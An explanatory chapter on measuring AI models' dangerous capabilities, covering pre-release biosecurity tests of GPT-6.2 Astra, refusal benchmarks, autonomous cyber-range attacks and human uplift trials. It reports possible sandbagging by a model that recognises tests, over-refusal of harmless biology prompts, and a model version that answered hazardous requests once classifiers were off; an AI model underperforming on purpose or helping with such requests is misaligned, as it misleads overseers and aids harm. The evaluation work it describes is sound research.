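Once a model exists, testers can measure what it does instead of judging a plan, as an ethics committee has to. A capability assessment usually has six steps. The testers choose an ability that could contribute to a particular kind of harm, build tasks that require it, and measure how well human experts do them. Then they try to get the model's best performance on the tasks, compare its behaviour with and without safeguards, and report the results and their uncertainty.

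SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers most of these steps in one case. SecureBio, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's flagship model in the three weeks before its public release on 17 November 2026.

### Knowledge, whole tasks and willingness

A score for a "dangerous capability" can measure any of three things. *Knowledge* is how well a model answers difficult questions about a subject. *Task performance* is how well it carries out a whole task, including planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. *Willingness* is how often it helps when asked. A model can score high on knowledge but low on task performance and willingness.

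*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing biology tests in much the same way. BioTIER is also SecureBio's own test of willingness. Its graders record only whether a model supplies the substance of what the user asked for, not whether the answer is accurate or complete, so a model that readily gives a wrong answer counts as willing. Such a model may be less dangerous than one that refuses nine requests in ten and answers the tenth correctly.

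Testers have increasingly moved from testing what a model knows towards testing whether it can carry out whole tasks. Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describes this as SecureBio's main change in 2025, when it began to concentrate on whether a model expands people's ability to cause harm, and not only on whether it knows biology. Knowledge tests remain useful because they are cheap and easy to repeat, and a model that fails them badly is unlikely to manage the whole task.

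### From a threat scenario to a task

Testers start with a threat scenario, a description of who wants to cause harm, what they want to achieve, which steps they would take and in what setting. They then look for a step that is difficult for those people today and that a model might make easier. If the step is already easy with a search engine, a high score on it is weak evidence that the model adds risk.

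The scenario also determines what the task has to include. A quiz about network protocols would leave out most of what the criminal group must do to lock a hospital's computers. Early tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had this problem. AISI had adapted them from "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers search a program for a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

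Biologists can't simply build a realistic version of the harm, so they use substitutes such as harmless organisms, computer simulations and questions about failed experiments, each of which may be easier or harder than the real work. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, for example, contains 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that it uses raw data because tests built around figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work. A model that reads a published chart correctly could still misread a blurred laboratory photograph.

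### Expert baselines

A score of 61% is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, the baseline for experts with doctorates is 21.6%, so a model that scores 61% is far above the expert baseline.

An expert baseline shows that a model's answers would be worth having, but not that the model could replace the expert. Virologists at work can ask a colleague, look at the sample again or spend a week on one problem. Most also specialise in a small part of the field, while a model can answer questions from all of it. Testers should report how much time the experts had and what they could look up, since a baseline from rushed experts makes the model look better by comparison.

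Experts aren't always the right comparison. If the threat scenario involves a person with little training, testers also need to know how well such people do without the model and, eventually, how much better they do with it. Measuring that improvement requires a trial with human participants.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full capability. Testers should put in at least as much effort as the people in the threat scenario would, because a determined attacker will keep trying after a first attempt fails.

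In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports testing capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and safety at the lowest settings it offers, which account for the vast majority of use. This is sensible, but "upper bound" is too strong, since later users may have better tools or make more attempts.

A model that usually fails at a task can still be likely to succeed at least once if it makes many attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. A tester who tried the task only once would probably record a failure, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 59 attempts, it exceeds 95%.

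Running the model twenty times helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked. Somebody breaking into a computer usually finds out at once, whereas checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks and expensive materials. A user who can't check and picks one of the twenty results at random has the same 5% chance of success as with a single attempt. If the user has an unreliable check that accepts every correct result but also one failure in ten, only about a third of the accepted results will be correct.

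The attempts may not be independent either. An average success rate of 5% across many tasks could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, so repeated attempts would not help. Testers can check for this by reporting the success rate for each task instead of a single average.

The same calculation limits what testers can conclude from failure. A model with a 5% success rate would fail twenty attempts in a row more than a third of the time. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row, which is a lot of testing if each attempt takes a day.

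### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

The model had two layers of protection against biological misuse. Classifiers, separate programs around the model, block requests they judge hazardous. The model has also learned in training to refuse such requests itself. SecureBio tested versions of the same underlying model with different combinations of these layers:

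- with both layers, as the public would use it
- with the classifiers off but the trained refusals in place
- "railfree", with neither layer, a version OpenAI has not released

The version without guardrails best shows what the model can do, and the version with both layers of protection comes closest to what an ordinary user would get. Switching off only the classifiers shows testers how much protection the model provides on its own.

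SecureBio used knowledge tests, agentic tests (in which the model carries out a long task with tools), BioTIER and questioning by its own virologists. These were the main capability results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6.2 Astra's score | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer difficult questions about laboratory virology | About 61% | About 3 points higher |
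| VCT-v2 | The same, with fewer shortcuts to the answer | About 61% | About 3 points higher |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer difficult questions about human pathogens | Far above the median expert | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer difficult questions about molecular biology | Far above the median expert | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | Answer highly specialised questions | Far above the median expert | Lower |
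| ReproBAIT | Rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task | No comparison given |
| A hazardous agentic task | Complete several steps on a computer | 69.8% | 3 points lower |

The results were mixed, and SecureBio reasonably concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up in biology. The previous generation had made clearer gains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any earlier model on three measures, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

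The three-point gain in virology is also small compared with the likely error. SecureBio put the VCT questions to each model at least ten times, which averages out random variation in the answers but doesn't remove the error from the choice of questions. On a test of 300 questions, that error alone would give a score of 61% a margin of about 5.5 points either way. The margin for the difference between two models is smaller, because both answered the same questions, but an assessor can still learn little about risk from a gain of this size.

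The knowledge scores leave out questions that the model refused. Suppose a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its ordinary score is 36%, and its "refusal-corrected" score is 60%. The corrected score is the better measure of knowledge if the refused questions are no harder than the rest. The correction probably distorted the results little, since four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62% on the VCT. Neither score measures how much help the public gets, which depends on the safeguards.

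### A fault behind a working safeguard

SecureBio's most important finding was that every version with full safeguards refused all requests on the hazardous agentic task throughout the assessment, but with the classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. Earlier models had refused them all in that condition. In some cases this version replaced the hazardous part of a request with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio warned that this help could still apply to the hazardous version of the request.

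After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off. Testing only the public configuration would have missed the fault, because the classifiers hid it. The fault still mattered because attackers sometimes get past classifiers with misleading prompts, known as jailbreaks, and a company may switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

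Made-up figures show how much a second layer of protection can add. If the classifiers miss 1 hazardous request in 100 and the model itself refuses 2% of those it receives, it answers about 98 of every 10,000 hazardous requests. If it refuses 95%, it answers about 5. This assumes the layers fail independently, which is optimistic because a well-disguised request may get past both.

The perfect score after the repair deserves some caution, because OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had found and the updated version faced the same test. Success on new kinds of hazardous task would be stronger evidence that OpenAI had repaired the model's general tendency to help, and not just the behaviour SecureBio found. But the episode is good evidence for outside testing before release, because the preliminary report arrived while OpenAI could still change the model.

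### BioTIER's three tiers

A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on a test made up only of hazardous requests, and would be useless to a biologist. BioTIER therefore measures refusals that should happen and refusals that shouldn't. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues divide them into three tiers:

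| Tier | Content | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Not general users, and only specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Biomedical DURC | Dual-use research of concern with a legitimate scientific use | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

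This is more useful than a single category of "dangerous biology" because it lets a company give different people different access. It also applies the idea of dual-use research of concern to particular questions rather than to a whole technology, which avoids the main fault of the attempt to rewrite the seven biological categories for AI.

The team gave each of the 52 models every prompt ten times, without tools or follow-up questions, to measure ordinary behaviour rather than what a persistent user could extract. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each answer contained what the user had requested. Their votes were unanimous about 96% of the time.

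The rate of correct refusals in the two upper tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the bottom tier, most models answered more than 98% of the prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary, so they would seldom affect a student asking about basic cell biology but might affect a biosafety officer. Developers change their safeguards after release, so these scores can go out of date within weeks.

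A user refused by one company's model can try another's. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the upper tiers, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. For a user who can choose any model, the weakest safeguards matter more than the average. The answers may still be wrong, and the most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or freely downloadable ones, which tend to be less capable. To estimate the danger, an assessor has to find out which models are both permissive and capable.

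### DualChem and questions with no right response

BioTIER's experts decided beforehand which prompts a model should answer. DualChem, which the American company Scale AI developed with a centre at NIST, deliberately uses questions that could come from either an honest chemist or a dangerous one. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists with advanced degrees wrote most of them, and experts with doctorates reviewed them.

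More than 30 models answered about 50% of the benchmark's questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks unaided and about 48% with a language model's help. The benchmark also covers judgment. The models frequently recognised that a question was dual-use but answered most of these questions anyway.

Sehwag treats it as a safety failure when a model recognises the risk in a question and answers anyway, which is only partly convincing. If the same question could help a graduate student repair an experiment, answering may be the right policy, particularly when the step is routine. A refusal rate can't show whether it is, because an ambiguous question has no single correct response.

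More worryingly, the models' ratings of how serious each scenario's misuse potential was agreed only weakly with those of human experts. A model that can spot a sensitive subject but can't judge how serious the risk is will tend to refuse harmless questions and answer some dangerous ones. Training it to refuse more often would make it answer fewer dangerous questions but refuse more harmless ones.

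### New biology tests in OpenAI's system card

Developers also run their own tests and describe them in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that inform its "High" rating from those for the more serious "Critical" rating, and lists others as informational. This helps readers see which results could change the company's decision and which explore a new idea.

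Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four unusual exercises. They go beyond established knowledge and try to measure scientific judgment, invention and independent work:

| Exercise | What the model has to do | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis | 21 unpublished results from seven academics |
| EUREKA-Bench | Devise and build new prediction methods in computational biology | Separate grades for accuracy and novelty |
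| Sequitur Research's laboratory simulation | Plan and carry out what would be several weeks of laboratory work | Three harmless organisms and no human guidance after the start |
| Threat ideation | Come up with new biological threats | Two pandemic experts using open-ended prompts on a railfree model |

A model's high score on a knowledge test may reflect memory, because its training data may have included the answers. Bio-Probe avoids this common problem by using 21 results that nobody had published, so the model could not have learned them from the scientific literature. However, the sample is very small. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 results correctly, it would score 67%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% expected from chance.

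EUREKA-Bench measures dangerous capability indirectly. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee, so it measures creativity on ordinary scientific problems. The benchmark grades accuracy and novelty separately, which makes sense because a novel method that doesn't work helps neither a scientist nor an attacker. But a model that is inventive at predicting protein stability, where a computer can check each idea in seconds, might be much less inventive in work where each idea needs a month of experiments.

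The laboratory simulation comes closest to testing a whole task. The model had to design the experiments, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. It had an advanced, well-equipped facility, so the result would apply better to a state laboratory than to someone working in a garage. According to the passages Turner quotes, the testers had not yet decided what score would be concerning. They should decide before testing the next model, because once they have seen the results, they could easily set the threshold just above them.

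The two pandemic experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at open-ended thinking about new threats. It struggled to combine known concepts creatively. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experts used minimal prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. Their finding therefore doesn't cover a trained virologist who supplies part of the idea and uses the model to work out the rest.

### Breaking into a simulated company

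Computer security allows a more realistic test than biology, because testers can let a model attack a real network that they own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy imitates a company network with fairly strong security. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, so a solution was not guaranteed, as it would be in a puzzle with a planted flaw. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had also gone through threat modelling and a security review, as a careful company's would.

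The models worked without human help and without their cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company.

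Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That is still very high, but it applies to only one network, Zero Energy. To estimate how often the model would succeed against companies in general, AISI would need to test it on many different networks, because more runs on Zero Energy would add little new information.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders is probably the more serious limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, so an attacker could make twenty attempts for about $1,000. But in a company with alert staff, each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker and shut them out, so the attempts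 are no longer independent.

Despite these limits, the result is strong evidence of task performance, and it agrees with OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is sound advice, because defenders who wait for proof from a real attack will act too late.

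### Why a low score rarely proves inability

A low score may result from the testers' prompts, tools or number of attempts, or from refusals they counted as mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's slightly lower score on SecureBio's hazardous task could therefore reflect weaker ability, ordinary variation or less effective elicitation.

The model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that Astra's results on OpenAI's tests for the High biology rating fell slightly, and worries that sandbagging might be the cause. Chance or a change in training could also produce a small decline, so the scores don't show that the model was sandbagging, but they don't rule it out either.

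Testers can look for hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model on a few similar tasks. If the copy suddenly does much better, the original could probably do the work but had not shown it. If a serious effort at such training fails, and hundreds of attempts with good tools also fail, there is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because the testers may have used a version that outsiders can't access. All three SecureBio configurations used the same underlying model, but on the hazardous task one refused every request and the railfree one refused none.

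### Limits on outside scrutiny

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Zero Energy was already saturated for both Astra models when AISI published its results. AISI could show that the models had passed a certain level, but not how far beyond it they were or which was better. A test can also stop being useful for risk assessment before any model reaches 100%. Once a model scores nearly three times as high as the experts on the VCT, it is unclear what another ten points would enable anyone to do.

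Building harder tests takes months, and outside testers may have only days to use them. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its preliminary report. In April 2026, it had one week with the versions of GPT-5.5 it was assessing, and found its results from agentic tests less conclusive than those from fixed questions. Short access affects agentic tests most because each run is long and a setup mistake can waste a day. A company that wants to know its model's limits could give testers earlier versions to practise on, so that they spend the final week measuring instead of fixing their software.

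Differences in format make published results hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting such evaluations. One version of the virology test in these reports had a single correct choice for each question, while another could have several. Guessing succeeds more often when only one choice is correct, so equal percentages on the two versions would not have meant equal ability. The reports also used different selections from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tasks.

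Secrecy is the hardest of these limits to remove. If testers published their most hazardous questions, readers would learn what to look up, and future models might learn the answers in training. Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme in BioTIER's top tier whose prompts most models answered every time, since naming it would reveal a gap in nearly everybody's safeguards. As a result, outside readers can't check whether those prompts are as dangerous as the experts believed, or whether the graders judged the answers correctly.

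A second group of vetted experts could review a random sample of the secret prompts and answers and publish how often it agreed with the first group. Developers receive BioTIER for use before release and could train a model to refuse its particular questions, so testers could also withhold some prompts from them. If the model did much worse on the withheld prompts, that would suggest its safeguards work less well against dangerous requests in general than against the prompts the developers had seen.

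## Measuring what people can do with the model

A model can outscore virologists on difficult questions and still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model helps by giving the same task to people with and without it and comparing how well they do. The improvement with the model is called the uplift.

Definitions of uplift vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, reports that some researchers count any gain in human performance as uplift, while AISI uses the word to mean help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions, with no human participants involved.

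### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. It tested whether AI would help them with tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

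An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. If people had chosen for themselves, the more motivated or capable ones might have picked AI, making the models seem more helpful than they were. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries above search results.

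The tasks were harmless stand-ins, such as keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and worked without human help. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each one came from, so their expectations couldn't influence the scores. Participants knew their own group, because no placebo can pass for a chatbot. The team also pre-registered its main outcome.

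Choosing the stand-in task is probably the hardest part of the design. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, draw on a small pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They want a task that resembles a step in a stated threat scenario and stays safe even when a participant gets it wrong. It should also be so hard that almost nobody can do it without AI, because otherwise AI has little room to improve participants' results. Dividing the task into independent stages lets someone who fails the first still attempt the second.

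### Difference, ratio and chance

Suppose a share *p*₀ of people succeed at a task without AI and a share *p*₁ succeed with it. Researchers can express uplift as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀, and the two can give very different impressions. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the success rate but adds only 0.2 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% adds 20 points but has a ratio of 1.5. The difference usually matters more for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes.

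Take an invented trial with 80 people in each group. Eight succeed without AI (10%) and twelve with it (15%), so the difference is 5 points and the ratio is 1.5. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between trials of this size, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 80 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 80) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points.

The approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from −5 to +15 points. Because it includes zero, a researcher would report "no significant effect". But the trial is also compatible with AI lowering the success rate by 5 points, or raising it by 15 points and so more than doubling it.

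A trial shows that uplift is small only if its interval excludes any uplift large enough to matter. If the researchers had decided beforehand that an uplift of 10 points would be worrying, this trial couldn't have ruled it out. If the true success rates were 10% and 15%, a trial of this size would also have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 680 people in each group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which sets out reporting criteria, therefore recommends that developers state what a small trial can and can't show.

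### Laboratory work and computer tasks

Trials have found much more uplift on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same contrast. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the main computer-based trial, which tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks.

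| Trial | Participants | Task | Internet only | With AI | Effect and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory procedure, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Too few people for a useful interval |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | The same 153 | Growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% | Difference 13.5 points (about −2 to +29) |
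| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding | About 5% | Just over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

In the Active Site trial, five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. By the formula above, the difference (AI group minus internet group) is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6. AI could therefore have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it, but it probably did not add close to the 15 points that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted (12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group). Both groups succeeded much less often than predicted, which left the trial with little power to detect a relative improvement.

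Other results suggest a smaller benefit. More of the AI group grew cells successfully, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

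The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices can't easily recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced it would have helped.

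The Los Alamos pilot looks more favourable to AI, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers' observations are more useful than the measured gap. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical power. That makes sense with ten people, but a regulator also needs to know how often novices succeed. Active Site showed that a larger trial can record both success rates and detailed observations.

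Zhang and colleagues' result is much clearer statistically, but their phrase "4.16 times more accurate" is easily misread. The figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points. The number of people is also smaller than it looks. Ten participants without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one coding task each.

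On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But on a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. This suggests that computer tasks show so much uplift because the model can often produce the whole answer, and the person only has to ask for it and not change it. In a lab, a novice still has to carry out the work, even when the model's answer is correct.

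The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task, on which people scored slightly worse with AI (53%, against 58% without it). Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the model had less to add. Zhang and colleagues also report that a required part of the instructions was missing, which makes this result less reliable.

### Written plans

In a third kind of trial, people write a plan for an imaginary attack, and experts grade it. Such a trial can cover everything from obtaining materials to avoiding the police without anyone doing anything dangerous. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The institute found no comparable trial by six other developers at that time.

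Amazon has since run a far larger study, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In it, 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a model that Amazon had not yet released, another used only the internet, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts who didn't know which participants had used AI rated the plans, and each plan's scores were based on four to six ratings.

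Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans did not, even though experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical cases. Good instruction from a model doesn't produce uplift if people can write nearly as good a plan without it, or if the plan fails for other reasons.

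A finding of "no material uplift" also does not rule out a real improvement of, say, 7% of the scale. Another weakness of the revision test is that no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra day of work.

Trials that use written plans, computer tasks or laboratory work can produce different results without any of them being wrong. A computer task has a checkable answer but may cover only a small part of the scenario. A written plan covers more, but experts who score it have to guess how it would turn out, because nobody carries it out. Laboratory work shows whether a person can carry out a procedure, but participants usually receive a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up.

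### Choices that change the answer

The result of a trial depends heavily on the comparison group. If that group has no reference materials, the AI group's advantage includes everything its members could have found in a textbook. To estimate marginal risk, researchers need to give the comparison group whatever people could use if the model didn't exist. In 2025 that mostly meant the internet, but today it increasingly includes other AI models. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam, the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download. A trial of a newer model could therefore give the comparison group Beam as well as the internet.

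People in the comparison group can also use AI when they aren't supposed to. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, but a quarter of the comparison group uses a chatbot at home. That group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The problem will get worse as search engines build in more AI.

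Novices are more numerous and easier to recruit, but experts may be more dangerous. A trained biologist can spot a wrong reagent and ask better follow-up questions, so the same model may help them more than it helps a novice. The chemistry graduates whose scores Sehwag reports gained 16 points on questions, though this is again weak evidence about laboratory work. But someone who already succeeds nine times in ten at a routine task has little left to gain, so trials with experts need harder, less familiar problems, for which success is difficult to define.

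Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, which suits a scenario where the user has bypassed them. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place and report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty overcoming them. This is worrying, but a count of blocked requests would be stronger evidence than participants not mentioning difficulty. Amazon tested its model before and after adding safety training and filters, and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after the changes, including the one for radiological plans.

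Uplift on one task can differ greatly from uplift on a whole workflow. Suppose five steps each succeed 70% of the time without AI and 80% with it, independently of one another. The chance of completing all five almost doubles, from 17% to 33%. If the workflow also has a sixth step, such as delicate handwork, that succeeds 5% of the time with or without AI, the overall chance rises only from 0.8% to 1.6%. The ratio stays the same, but the absolute gain falls from 16 percentage points to 0.8. A trial that leaves out the hardest step will overstate how many more people could finish.

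### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is easier to study realistically than biology because researchers can observe the real activity, such as a conversation about tax policy, rather than a proxy for it. Unlike most uplift trials, the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compare an AI system working alone with a skilled person working alone. This is the relevant comparison for a campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers.

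In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated a policy, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The selected and expert human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, because the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics.

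| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Champion-level debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

These intervals are narrow because the experiments were large and because every conversation was scored on a 100-point scale, which carries more information than a pass or fail. Narrow intervals can also provide good evidence of a near-zero difference. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Persuasion tracked the number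 of claims more closely than the number of accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. AI's effect was just over three times as large in the study's current version, but this ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is more reliable.

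Much of the advantage had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could detect no effect on donations after about four and a half months. Participants had typically talked for 14 minutes, which few voters would do with an uninvited chatbot. The covert persuasion experiment found a far smaller effect.

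### From volunteers to real attackers

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The trial's models date from mid-2025, more than a year before GPT-6.2 Astra, so its results can't rule out a large benefit from today's models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes in a post for METR (2026) that researchers run a large trial about every six months and rely on quicker tests in between. If a trial finds a problem, the developer can strengthen the safeguards. Righetti acknowledges that this works only for hosted models, not for those people have already downloaded.

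The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench question set, but it took four people more than a year. Once the participants and the laboratory are in place, adding another model costs little. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such trials, rather than money.

Participants used the tool poorly, which is another reason uplift may grow. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. Using AI more did not predict success at growing cells, so more practice may not be enough without better training. Researchers can partly separate the model's limits from the user's by also testing the model alone, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the model scores much higher alone than people do when using it, they could achieve more with the same model once they learn to trust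 its better answers or get software that uses it well.

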